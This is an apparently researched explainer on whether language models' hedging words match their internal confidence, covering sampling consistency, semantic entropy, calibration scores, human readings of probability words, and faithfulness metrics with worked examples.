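# Whether language models' hedging words track their internal confidence

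## Hedging words, internal confidence and how the two are compared

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, often soften what they write with "probably", "I think" or "I'm not sure, but". Linguists call these words and phrases hedges, and papers on language models also call them epistemic markers. Some hedges, such as "likely" and "almost certain", name a level of likelihood and are called estimative words.

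Researchers can measure a model's internal confidence in an answer in several ways. They can read the probability the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) it writes, ask the same question repeatedly to see whether the answer changes, or examine the activations, the numbers the network computes on the way to its output. The question is whether the model's hedging words track these measures. This matters in practice because, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues note in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), many deployed systems do not expose the internal signals, and users have only what the model writes about its own certainty.

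### One question, ten answers

Suppose someone asks a model ten times, each time in a new conversation, what year a certain film came out. The answers can differ because models usually pick each token at random, weighted by its probability. The model answers 1987 six times, 1989 three times and 1990 once.

Sampling consistency is the share of repeated answers that agree with, or do not contradict, a given statement. For "1987" it is 6/10, or 0.6. The formula most used in work on hedging comes from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*. For a statement $A$ and $k$ further sampled answers $A_1, \ldots, A_k$:

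$$\mathrm{conf}(A) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[A \text{ contradicts } A_i]$$

They drew 20 further answers per question and used a second language model to identify which ones contradicted the first answer. They counted contradictions rather than differences in meaning because answers such as "Honolulu" and "Hawaii" can differ in meaning and still be consistent.

Semantic entropy measures the spread of all the answers together. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). The method samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing (two answers share a group if each implies the other), and computes the entropy of the groups:

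$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\ln p(c)$$

where $p(c)$ is the probability of group $c$. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 the three terms are 0.31, 0.36 and 0.23, which add up to about 0.90 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Ten identical answers would give 0, and ten different ones 2.30. Taking $p(c)$ from simple counts, as in this example, gives what Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call the discrete version. They needed it for GPT-4, which at the time did not expose its probabilities. The standard version adds up the token probabilities of the sampled wordings in each group, and the two performed about equally well.

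Token probability needs no repetition. The probability of a whole answer $s$ to a question $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed given the tokens before it:

$$p(s \mid x) = \prod_i p(s_i \mid s_{<i}, x)$$

This is easy to use on a multiple-choice question. Zhang and colleagues rescale the scores of the option tokens to sum to 1 and take the probability of the chosen option. An open question is harder. Suppose the film model starts its answer with the bare year half the time, and otherwise writes "In 1987" or "It came out in 1987". If it splits the year into the tokens "19" and "87", with probabilities 0.5 and 0.6, the string "1987" gets only 0.30. But the factor of 0.5 reflects only how the model begins its answer, so the model may put 0.6 on the year itself, with the other 0.30 on the longer wordings.

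Kuhn and colleagues illustrate the effect with the capital of France. If "Paris" has probability 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1, the entropy is 0.94 over wordings but 0.33 over meanings. Lin, Hilton and Evans had already objected in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) that token probabilities concern ways of expressing a claim, whereas a person who hedges is hedging the claim itself. One can sometimes add up the probabilities of every paraphrase, but a complex claim has no clear limit on how many there are. Length also distorts an answer's probability, since every extra token multiplies it by a number no greater than 1. The usual remedy is to average the log-probability per token, which works tolerably in practice but, as Farquhar and colleagues concede, has little theoretical justification.

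### Faithful and factual calibration

Comparing a hedge with the 0.6 requires a number for the hedge. Yona and colleagues use decisiveness, the probability a reader would assign to a statement, judging only by the answer's wording. In the examples they wrote for their judge model, "I think" scores 0.8, and an answer that leaves two options open scores 0.5 for each. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, reverse the scale and measure expressed doubt, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth".

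The table below gives plausible values for the film. People and models differ in the numbers they attach to hedges, so the second column is only a reasonable reading.

| Answer | Decisiveness | Sampling consistency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1987" | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "Probably 1987" | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "I'm not sure, but maybe 1987" | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

"Probably 1987" fits best. The flat answer overstates the model's consistency and the last one understates it, and Yona and colleagues penalise both errors alike. Their faithfulness score is 1 minus the average gap, so the three answers earn 0.6, 0.9 and 0.7. (The cMFG score, standard in later evaluations, averages faithfulness over levels of internal confidence.)

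Liu and Cohan's *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses "faithful calibration" to mean agreement between the confidence a model expresses and its internal confidence, whether or not its answer is correct. Factual calibration is agreement between the confidence a model expresses and how often it is right.

An answer can be faithful to a model's internal confidence and still be false. Suppose a film came out in 1989, but a model answers 1987 all ten times it is asked. Its sampling consistency is 1.0 and its semantic entropy is 0, so answering "1987" without a hedge is perfectly faithful.

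Better hedging cannot always make a model both factually and faithfully calibrated. Suppose this model gives the same answer ten times out of ten on each of many questions, and is right on 70% of them. Factual calibration would require it to say "probably", to match its accuracy, while faithful calibration would require it to answer without hedging, to match its internal confidence. The two requirements agree only when internal confidence matches accuracy. Yona and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about a model that was trained on conspiracy forums and is very confident of a falsehood it learned there. A hedge based on whether the claim is true would misrepresent that model's confidence.

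Improving factual calibration can make hedges less faithful to a model's internal confidence. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports an experiment on four models that combined prompts asking for hedges with existing methods for improving factual calibration. Two of the methods made the hedges much less faithful: one that asks for facts and reflection before a confidence estimate, and one that gives less weight to irrelevant tokens. Temperature scaling, which rescales the model's probabilities, did not. Lin and colleagues describe the opposite failure, in which a model is well calibrated because it imitates a well-calibrated person, even though its own internal state is different.

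Yona and colleagues defend faithfulness as a goal on the grounds that factual calibration is hard for a model that cannot distinguish its true statements from its false ones. Such a model could be factually calibrated only by hedging everything equally, and its hedges would then carry no information. Its own uncertainty, however, is in principle always available to it. This defence is fair, but readers care about the truth, and a faithful hedge helps them only as far as the internal signal behind it tracks correctness.

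### Scoring confidence against correctness

Three scores are common in this literature. All three use a confidence $p_i$ between 0 and 1 and an outcome $y_i$ for each of $n$ answers, where $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.

Expected calibration error (ECE) starts from a simple ideal: of 100 answers given with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, set out the form that most later work follows. It sorts answers into bins $B_m$ by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

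$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

An answer with confidence 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25 whether it is right or wrong. Lower is better for both ECE and the Brier score, but a perfectly calibrated model can have an ECE of 0 and a Brier score well above 0, because the Brier score also depends on how close confidence is to 1 for right answers and to 0 for wrong ones.

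AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) ignores the values and looks only at their order. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random, with confidences $C^{+}$ and $C^{-}$. Then, in the form given in *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), with ties counting one half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(C^{+} > C^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(C^{+} = C^{-})$$

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, explain AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Halving every confidence would make a well-calibrated model's ECE much worse but leave its AUROC unchanged.

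Suppose a model is right 20% of the time and attaches "20%" to every answer. All its answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.2, so its ECE is 0. Its Brier score is $0.2 \times 0.8^2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.16$. Every pair of answers is a tie, so its AUROC is 0.5. The model has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, give this as the reason to report ECE alongside the other two scores. The problem does occur with weak models. When Lin and colleagues tried smaller models on arithmetic, the models did so badly that a guess of 0% for every question would have looked reasonably calibrated.

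A confidence score can also have a high ECE and a perfect AUROC. Suppose a model with the same 20% accuracy assigns 60% confidence to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1, since a cut-off between the two values would catch every error, but its ECE is 0.48 and its Brier score is 0.23. ECE alone therefore does not show whether a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

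AUROC also gives a rough idea of how useful hedges would be to a reader if they tracked internal confidence faithfully. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.79, against 0.69 for entropy over wordings. A model whose hedges matched its semantic entropy exactly would give useful warnings, but it would still express more confidence in many wrong answers than in some correct ones.

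Comparisons between hedges and internal confidence also need care, because stated confidence can rise and fall with internal confidence without being close to it in value. For example, it could always be 0.3 higher than internal confidence. Zhang and colleagues test these two properties separately, and also test whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

### The residual stream, probes and steering

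Token probabilities and repeated samples come from a model's output. Other research looks at the model's activations, mostly in the residual stream. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The residual stream is a vector, or long list of numbers, that the model keeps at each token position and updates at each layer. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every layer as reading from this vector and adding its result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the token's original representation and everything the earlier layers added. Information stays there unless a later layer removes it, so the stream is a natural place to look for a record of confidence.

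A probe is a simple classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a language model's activations, without changing the model. A common form is logistic regression, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $h$ is the activation vector, $w$ and $b$ are learned, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A probe trained on whether answers were correct estimates correctness, while one trained on semantic entropy estimates how much the model's own answers vary in meaning. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it when choosing its words.

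Steering tests whether the model uses a particular direction in its activations. The researcher adds a chosen vector $v$ to the activations while the model is running, $h' = h + \alpha v$, and observes how the output changes. The value of $\alpha$ sets the strength, and a negative value pushes the activations in the opposite direction. Ji and colleagues obtained such a vector by averaging activations over questions the model answered with much expressed doubt and subtracting the average over questions it answered with little. If adding the vector makes answers more hesitant and adding a random vector of the same size does not, the direction plausibly has a causal role in hedging.

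### What each measure misses

All of these quantities are imperfect measures of the model's confidence. Zhang and colleagues describe token probabilities as a proxy that is often miscalibrated, and the same caution applies to the others. When a hedge and a measure disagree, the measure may be wrong.

Token probability reflects both uncertainty about the claim and uncertainty about how to word it. Sampling consistency avoids this problem, but *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that it is coarse. If six of ten samples match, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. The result also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how readily the model picks less likely tokens.

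Semantic entropy is calculated for a question, not for each answer, so "1987" and "1990" share the same 0.90 nats even though the model gave one six times and the other once. It also depends on how the answers are grouped. On a question about the launch of a television service, Farquhar and colleagues' method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" into different groups and wrongly flagged the model as uncertain. A count of contradictions would have found none. A model that replies "I don't know" every time has low semantic entropy, which Ji and colleagues treat as an artefact of the measure.

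Agreement among samples also fails to detect an error that the model repeats every time. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) suggests that token probability can sometimes catch such an error, if the model assigns low probability to the answer it keeps giving. Probes may do better. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found that probes trained on correctness far outperformed semantic entropy on questions built around common misconceptions. The probes only matched semantic entropy on standard questions, and a probe trained on one dataset scored between 0.39 and 0.66 AUROC on others, so some of what it learned was specific to its training questions.

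## How models turn hedging words into numbers

The numbers that people attach to hedges are the baseline for judging how a model reads them.

### What people take the words to mean

In March 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Sherman Kent, who was partly responsible for the estimate, what odds he had in mind. Kent said 65%, which startled the official, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed to the wording, and their figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

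Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) recounts the episode and proposes a scale of five bands, each with a margin and a list of synonyms. For *Perception of Probability Words* (2019), Wade Fagen-Ulmschneider asked 123 people, mostly undergraduates, to assign a percentage to each of 17 expressions. In the table, Kent's values for "likely", "unlikely" and "improbable" are those of the bands that list these words as synonyms.

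| Expression | Kent's band | Survey median | Middle half of survey answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 87–99% | 95% | 90–98% |
| Likely | 63–87% | 70% | 65–75% |
| Probable | 63–87% | 70% | 60–75% |
| About even | 40–60% | 50% | 50–50% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 20% | 10–30% |
| Improbable | 20–40% | 10% | 5–22.5% |

Kent's scale and the survey agree well in the upper half of the probability range but less well in the lower half, where the survey puts "improbable" far outside Kent's band. A fixed scale also does little to change how people interpret such words. Fagen-Ulmschneider describes a study of 23 NATO officers who knew Kent's scale and did not use it.

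*Quantifying Probabilistic Expressions* (Mosteller and Youtz, 1990) pooled 20 studies covering 52 expressions, with students, physicians and science writers among the respondents. For most expressions the averages varied only modestly between studies, but "possible" was an exception. Kent had already complained that people use it both for any chance above zero and for a low chance, somewhere below 40, 30 or 20%. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that respondents in the pooled data split between readings near zero and near 50%. The paper uses a human average of about 37% for the word, which describes neither group.

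People can also disagree about what ordinary words mean even when the average interpretation is stable. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that each person tends to interpret such words consistently, but interpretations differ between people, so one person takes "likely" to mean at least a 50% chance and another at least 75%.

### Asking a model

In the basic test, researchers give a language model a sentence containing a hedge and ask for a probability. They repeat this with many sentences, and sometimes many speakers' names, so that the result doesn't depend on one topic. Studies differ in whose probability they ask for. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave models statements such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked how likely the model itself thought this was.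 Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, attributed each hedged statement to a named speaker and asked how likely that speaker thought it was. Petridis and colleagues asked about the hedging word alone.

In *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, Sileo and Moens (2022) ran an early test that didn't require models to produce a number. They took pairs of sentences for which annotators had estimated how likely the second was, given the first. They wrote one version of the second sentence with the hedge closest to that estimate and another with a hedge at least 40 points off, then checked which version the model scored as more plausible. For example, if a man in a white shirt is taking a picture, "It is certain that a man takes a picture" should score higher than the same claim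 with "unlikely".

GPT-2 picked the right version 45.6% of the time and RoBERTa 53.2%. Guessing would give 50%, and two human researchers scored 89.5%. Fine-tuning raised RoBERTa to 84.4%, so a network of that size could learn the task, but RoBERTa had not learned it from its original training in any form this test could detect.

Two years later the models were much closer to people. Tang and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the answers to Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey. GPT-4's medians matched the human medians exactly for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". They differed by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 for "probable" and "unlikely". GPT-3.5 differed significantly from people on 11 of the 17 expressions and GPT-4 on 12, so the more capable model was no closer. Some of these differences were small, such as GPT-3.5's 5-point difference for "probable".

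### Eleven words, nineteen models

Petridis and colleagues ran a much broader comparison in 2026, with 19 models ranging from Mistral-7B, a small open model, to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They gave every model 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", ten times each. One prompt asked for only a number from 0 to 100. Another also asked for a reason of three or four sentences. Both prompts defined 0, 50 and 100 because some models had reversed the scale in early trials.

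With the number-only prompt, the models' average values put the words in the same order as people's did. The values for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly matched people's and hardly varied between models. "Possible" varied most, and its average of about 51% was well above the human figure of 37%.

The models also gave the other words higher values than people did, including the negative ones. This makes the models' readings more symmetrical than people's. If "likely" and "unlikely" were perfectly symmetrical, their values would add up to 100, but people's add up to 85 and the models' to about 96. For "probable" and "improbable" the sums are 84 and 91. Reagan, Mosteller and Youtz had already found this asymmetry in people in *Quantitative Meanings of Verbal Probability Expressions*, where most positive expressions were closer to 50% than their negative counterparts.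 Petridis and colleagues suspect that models inflate negative words more than positive ones, but the difference averages only 2.1 points and is borderline in their tests (p = 0.05 and 0.067).

Asking for an explanation made most models' numbers more consistent between runs, but it also increased the differences between models and did not bring their numbers closer to people's. Small open models such as Qwen-14B and Llama3-8B moved further from the human values for "possible" and "probable".

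In some cases, asking for explanations made a model's answers less consistent, and the written reasons show why. For "impossible", GPT-5.4 nano sometimes gave reasons for a value near zero and sometimes for 50%, and at least once it reversed the scale and answered 90%. In several runs, the open model gpt-oss-20b estimated the wrong thing, which was how often the text of the prompt would occur in ordinary writing, and so gave 1% for "almost certain". Some stronger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, gave nearly constant answers for most words, but their answers for "possible" began to vary when they had to include an explanation. Petridis and colleagues think that the explanations bring out the word's two readings. That is plausible, though ten runs per word are too few to show two peaks in the answers.

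### From number to word and back

The same team also tested whether each model was consistent when converting numbers to words and back. They gave the model a random number from 0 to 100 and asked for a matching word or short phrase. In a separate query, they gave the model its own phrase and asked for a number. The error is the absolute difference between the two numbers, averaged over 150 trials per model.

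Some error is unavoidable, because a model with few phrases has to round. Suppose it can only ever return $k$ different numbers, spaced as well as possible. Each then covers a stretch of the scale $100/k$ wide, and a random point in that stretch lies on average a quarter of its width from the middle:

$$\text{smallest possible average error} = \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{100}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

With $k = 1$ this gives 25, the error of a model that ignores the question and always answers 50.

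| Model | Average error | Smallest possible for its $k$ |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.0 | 2.8 |
| Gemma4 26B | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0 | 1.8 |
| Gemma4 8B | 20.7 | 1.3 |
| Qwen-14B | 26.3 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 26.8 | 2.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 27.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the 19 models did well. An error of 5 points is small compared with how much people differ on "probable", where the middle half of their answers spans 15 points. Larger models usually beat smaller ones of the same family, as with the two Gemma models here.

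Four models did worse than a constant answer of 50. To test whether they were answering at random, Petridis and colleagues shuffled each model's final numbers among its starting numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled error was as low as the real one. Only Mistral-7B was indistinguishable from chance (p = 0.10). Llama3-8B was borderline, and the other two models' final numbers clearly kept some information about the starting numbers. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases about as consistently as the average model, and most of its error came from turning them back into numbers, which fits its tendency to flip the scale.

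### When the model disagrees with the speaker

A hedging word on its own contains no claim for a model to assess, but in real use hedges are attached to claims. Belem and colleagues tested whether a model can separate a speaker's uncertainty about a claim from its own estimate of whether the claim is true.

First, 94 people read sentences of the form "[Speaker] believes it is [expression] that [statement]", with 14 different expressions, and estimated in steps of 5 points how probable the speaker thought the statement was. There were 60 statements, all impossible to check, such as that the speaker's boss has two pets. The answers gave a distribution $P(k \mid u)$, the share of people who chose the number $k$ for the expression $u$. A model that answers $k$ for $u$ scores $P(k \mid u)$, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person gave the same answer.

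Someone who always gave the most popular number would score only 27.6%, because people disagree so much. Individual people averaged 17.6%. Gemini scored 25.4%, GPT-4 24.4% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 23.6%, while two small models, OLMo 7B and Gemma 2B, scored 11.1% and 8.1%. Seven of the ten models did significantly better than the average individual. However, a high score on this measure means staying close to the typical human reading, and the models' answers varied much less than people's.

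Belem and colleagues then tested claims that a model could judge for itself. They turned 30 easy trivia questions into 60 true and false statements, such as that the capital of Peru is Lima, and again asked only what the speaker believed. Agreement with the human distribution fell by an average of 4.3 points for the models and 0.9 for people. The six best models gave numbers that averaged 7 points lower for false statements than for true ones, even though the speaker had used the same hedging word. The models' own beliefs had therefore affected their estimates of how sure the speaker was.

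The gap between the numbers for true and false statements was by far the largest for "possible", at 49.5 points. The model's own opinion probably has the most influence when a word has no settled value.

The effect held up in two further checks. On 400 statements drawn from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a gap, from 5.9 points for OLMo to 17.3 for the larger Llama 3. When Belem and colleagues used the models' full probabilities instead of the single most probable number at each step, the gaps were 11.4 points for GPT-4o, 11.7 for GPT-4 and 27.9 for ChatGPT. The effect also appears in writing tasks. When asked for headlines about two studies that both called their finding "probable", ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans drive climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccines and autism.

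These models date from 2024 or earlier. The 2026 comparison of 19 models includes much newer ones, but it tested hedging words without a speaker or a statement, so it can't show whether the leak has shrunk.

The leak could also distort measurements of faithfulness. If the judge model that scores decisiveness treats an answer as false, it may score the wording as more doubtful than a person would.

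### Changes of language and setting

Tang and colleagues translated their 15 test sentences into Chinese and gave them to the same models. The estimates for most expressions changed little, but those for "highly likely" shifted by 10 points in both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and those for "we doubt" shifted by 65 points in GPT-3.5 and 40 in GPT-4. ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed by 40 points from the English-speaking survey respondents on "we doubt". One possible reason is that the common Chinese verb for doubting, *huáiyí*, can also mean suspecting that something is true, which would reverse the meaning of the phrase.

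Swapping "he" and "she" in the test sentences made almost no difference to the models' numbers. For some low-probability phrases, the numbers did differ by 4 or 5 points between the gendered sentences and the neutral ones. But the neutral sentences were about things like concerts and airfields, while the gendered ones were about a person's daily habits, so the difference may have had nothing to do with gender.

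The numbers change far more when models choose between bets. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, had models choose between a stated chance of winning $100 and a chance described only by a hedge such as "likely". They estimated each hedge's value by varying the stated chance to find where the model's preference switched. The order of the words stayed broadly sensible, but their values varied widely between models. "Likely" came out at 65% for one version of Qwen2.5 and about 5% for a smaller one. "Possible" came out at between 36% and 55% for four models and about 4% for the other three, which included GPT-5-Mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash. The lowest stated chance was 5%, so a value of about 4% means those three usually chose a stated 5% chance over a "possible" win.

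All seven models put "likely" below the 80% that Wang and colleagues list for people, so their description of the values as roughly in line with human judgments is hard to accept for that word. But the bets may measure more than the meaning of the words. A model that tends to avoid vague odds would choose the stated chance more often, which would make its values look too low.

The numbers people assign to hedging words also vary with the setting. For "possible", Wang and colleagues use a human value of 60%, taken from Belem and colleagues' participants, who read the word in a full sentence. The value in the older pooled data is 37%. The 19 models averaged 51%, between the two human values.

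### Hedges as models write them

Chatbots rarely stick to a list of 11 or 17 expressions. They use phrases like "If I recall correctly, it might have been", for which no survey gives a value. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, collected human ratings for such sentences and used similar sentences to fine-tune a model. They had GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro write 40,000 answers at five levels of confidence, then paid online workers to rate how confident 10,000 of the answers sounded, from 0 to 100. Five people rated each sentence.

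One of their examples is an unhedged sentence about two people first meeting in South Carolina. Its five ratings average 78, while another example, with "I'm positive that", averages 90. Work on faithfulness usually scores every unhedged statement as fully decisive, so it may overstate how certain these statements sound to readers.

Tao and colleagues then trained a small network, DistilRoBERTa, to predict the average rating from the sentence. Its mean squared error was 50.7, so its predictions were typically off by about 7 points. Judge models with various prompts had mean squared errors between 183 and 385, or typical misses of about 14 to 20 points. The small network also takes about a second to process a set of answers, while a judge model takes about ten minutes.

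The comparison somewhat favours the small network. It learned from the same pool of raters who supplied the test scores, while the judges had to infer how those raters used the scale. One of the judge prompts, adapted from Yona and colleagues, also gives refusals the top score of 1, whereas the raters were told to give them 0. The test set has 11 refusals among its 1,622 sentences, and a judge that followed this prompt on all of them could add as much as 68 to its error from those sentences alone.

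Readers also disagree more than the ratings suggest. Before averaging, Tao and colleagues discarded every rating more than one standard deviation from the mean for its confidence level, which left about a quarter of the 50,000. They then kept only sentences with at least three remaining ratings. Some of the discarded ratings were careless, such as scores of 100 for a refusal, but the rule also removes ratings from people who honestly read a phrase differently. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that "I believe the answer is apple" could reasonably mean 30% or 70%. If half of readers take it to mean 30% and half 70%, the average is 50%, and a model that uses the phrase when it is 50% confident misleads both groups. Predicting the full spread of readings would avoid this, but the researchers consider that difficult for such varied hedges.

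### Reading a hedge and using one

A model may interpret hedging words well without using them in a way that matches its own confidence. The tests above don't check for this match, because the prompt supplies the hedging word or, in the round-trip test, a number that the experimenter picked at random. Petridis and colleagues warn that people will underestimate the probability behind a model's "unlikely", because models assign the word a higher probability than people do. That follows only if the probability a model assigns to "unlikely" when reading it matches the model's internal confidence when writing it, and their experiments did not measure internal confidence.

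Tang and colleagues came a little closer to testing whether hedging words track confidence by having GPT-4 choose the words. They gave it 20 measurements and asked it to pick a phrase, from "is almost certainly" down to "is almost certainly not", for the chance that the next one would fall in a certain range. GPT-4 did better than chance but was far from consistent, and it tended to keep the same phrase as the level of confidence rose across questions. The task still tested uncertainty in the measurements, not in what GPT-4 knew. A model could turn "likely" into 70% every time and still write "likely" before an answer it gives in only three samples out of ten.

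## Whether hedges in answers match the consistency of those answers

Testing whether a model's hedges follow its own uncertainty requires letting the model write both the claim and the hedge. Yona and colleagues built such a test, and most later studies of faithful calibration adapt it.

### How the test works

A judge model, which in 2024 was Google's Gemini Ultra, first splits an answer into assertions. A reply about Barack Obama might state flatly that he is an American politician and then add "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure". This makes two assertions, one decisive and one hedged. The judge scores the decisiveness of each one, and 20 further answers give its sampling consistency. The faithfulness of an answer $R$ with assertions $A_1, \ldots, A_n$ is 1 minus the average gap between the two:

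$$F(R) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

Suppose the model in the earlier film example answers "It came out in 1987 and was probably shot in Spain", and 80% of its samples agree on Spain. The year has a decisiveness of 1.0 and a consistency of 0.6, a gap of 0.4. The location has a decisiveness of 0.7 and a consistency of 0.8, a gap of 0.1. The answer scores $1 - (0.4 + 0.1)/2 = 0.75$. Adding "probably" to the year as well would cut its gap to 0.1 and raise the score to 0.9.

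Averaging these scores over many questions would flatter models that face easy ones. If a model never hedges, its faithfulness on each answer equals its consistency, so a set of easy questions with an average consistency of 0.9 would earn it 0.9. To prevent this, Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten bins by consistency, from 0–0.1 up to 0.9–1, and take the average score $\bar F_j$ in each. The cMFG score gives every bin the same weight, however many answers it holds:

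$$\mathrm{cMFG} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \bar F_j$$

Questions that the model declines to answer drop out of the calculation.

### What a model can score without tracking its confidence

With equal weights, cMFG treats a model as if its consistency were spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that always asserts is then off by 0.5 on average, so it scores 0.5. More generally, a model that uses the same decisiveness $d$ in every answer scores

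$$1 - \frac{d^2 + (1-d)^2}{2}$$

The score is highest at $d = 0.5$, where it is 0.75. Putting "probably" (0.7) in front of every answer gives a score of 0.71. A model that picks its decisiveness uniformly at random between 0 and 1 scores 0.67, because two such numbers differ by a third on average.

These values conflict with what the papers say. Yona and colleagues give 0.5 as the baseline both for a model that always answers decisively and for one with a random level of decisiveness. This is right for the first model, but it is right for the second only if "random" means flipping a coin between complete certainty and complete doubt. A model can reach 0.7 without hedging its inconsistent answers any more than its consistent ones, so scores between 0.5 and 0.75 are weak evidence that hedges track consistency.

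### The 2026 revision

Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, replaced cMFG with a variant called cMFG\* because of how cMFG handles empty bins. For example, a model whose consistency never falls below 0.6 fills only four of the ten bins. If its hedges match its consistency perfectly, its cMFG should be 1, but entering 0.5 for each of the six empty bins lowers the score to 0.70.

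The new score sorts the answers by consistency and cuts them into groups of equal size, so that no group is empty. Each group then counts in proportion to the width $w_j$ of the stretch of the consistency scale that it covers:

$$\mathrm{cMFG}^{*} = \frac{\sum_j w_j \bar F_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

The perfectly faithful model now scores 1. But the baseline has also changed, because the score averages only over the range of consistency that the model shows. A model that never hedges now scores roughly the midpoint of its own range, though Liu and colleagues still give 0.5 as the baseline for random or constant confidence. The table shows what simple policies score if consistency is spread evenly over the range.

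| Policy | Consistency from 0 to 1 | Consistency from 0.6 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always assert (1.0) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always "I think" (0.8) | 0.66 | 0.90 |
| Always "probably" (0.7) | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Always a medium hedge (0.5) | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Random level from 0 to 1 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Coin flip between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The baseline also shifts when a model's consistency is unevenly spread. Suppose consistency runs from 0 to 1, and only a tenth of the answers fall below 0.7, averaging 0.55. With ten groups, the lowest group covers 70% of the scale and gets 70% of the weight. A model that always asserts then scores about $0.7 \times 0.55 + 0.3 \times 0.85 = 0.64$, whereas it would score 0.5 with an even spread. Two models' cMFG\* scores are therefore hard to compare without knowing how consistent each model's answers were.

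### Results from 2024 and 2025

The original test covered three Gemini models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on two sets of factual questions: PopQA, which asks for facts such as who directed a film, often an obscure one, and Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. When the prompt only asked for a one-sentence answer, none of the five models hedged, even though their mean consistency on PopQA was at most about 0.8. Their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57, about the score a model would get by never hedging. GPT-4 scored 0.57 without hedging, so differences of a few hundredths between models mean little.

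Yona and colleagues also told the models to hedge when uncertain, which raised the best scores to 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra, both on PopQA. They took these scores as evidence of poor faithfulness. The scores look even worse next to the simple policies above, since writing "probably" every time would have scored slightly more than 0.70. The paper's plots showed only a weak correlation between decisiveness and consistency, as models hedged some answers they gave consistently and asserted some they gave inconsistently.

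The instruction sometimes changed the answer as well as the wording. In one example, a model said without hedging that Harold Pinter was the screenwriter of *The Dress*. When the prompt included sample hedged answers, it wrote that the screenwriter was "probably Alex van Warmerdam". Comparing decisiveness under two prompts can therefore mean comparing different claims.

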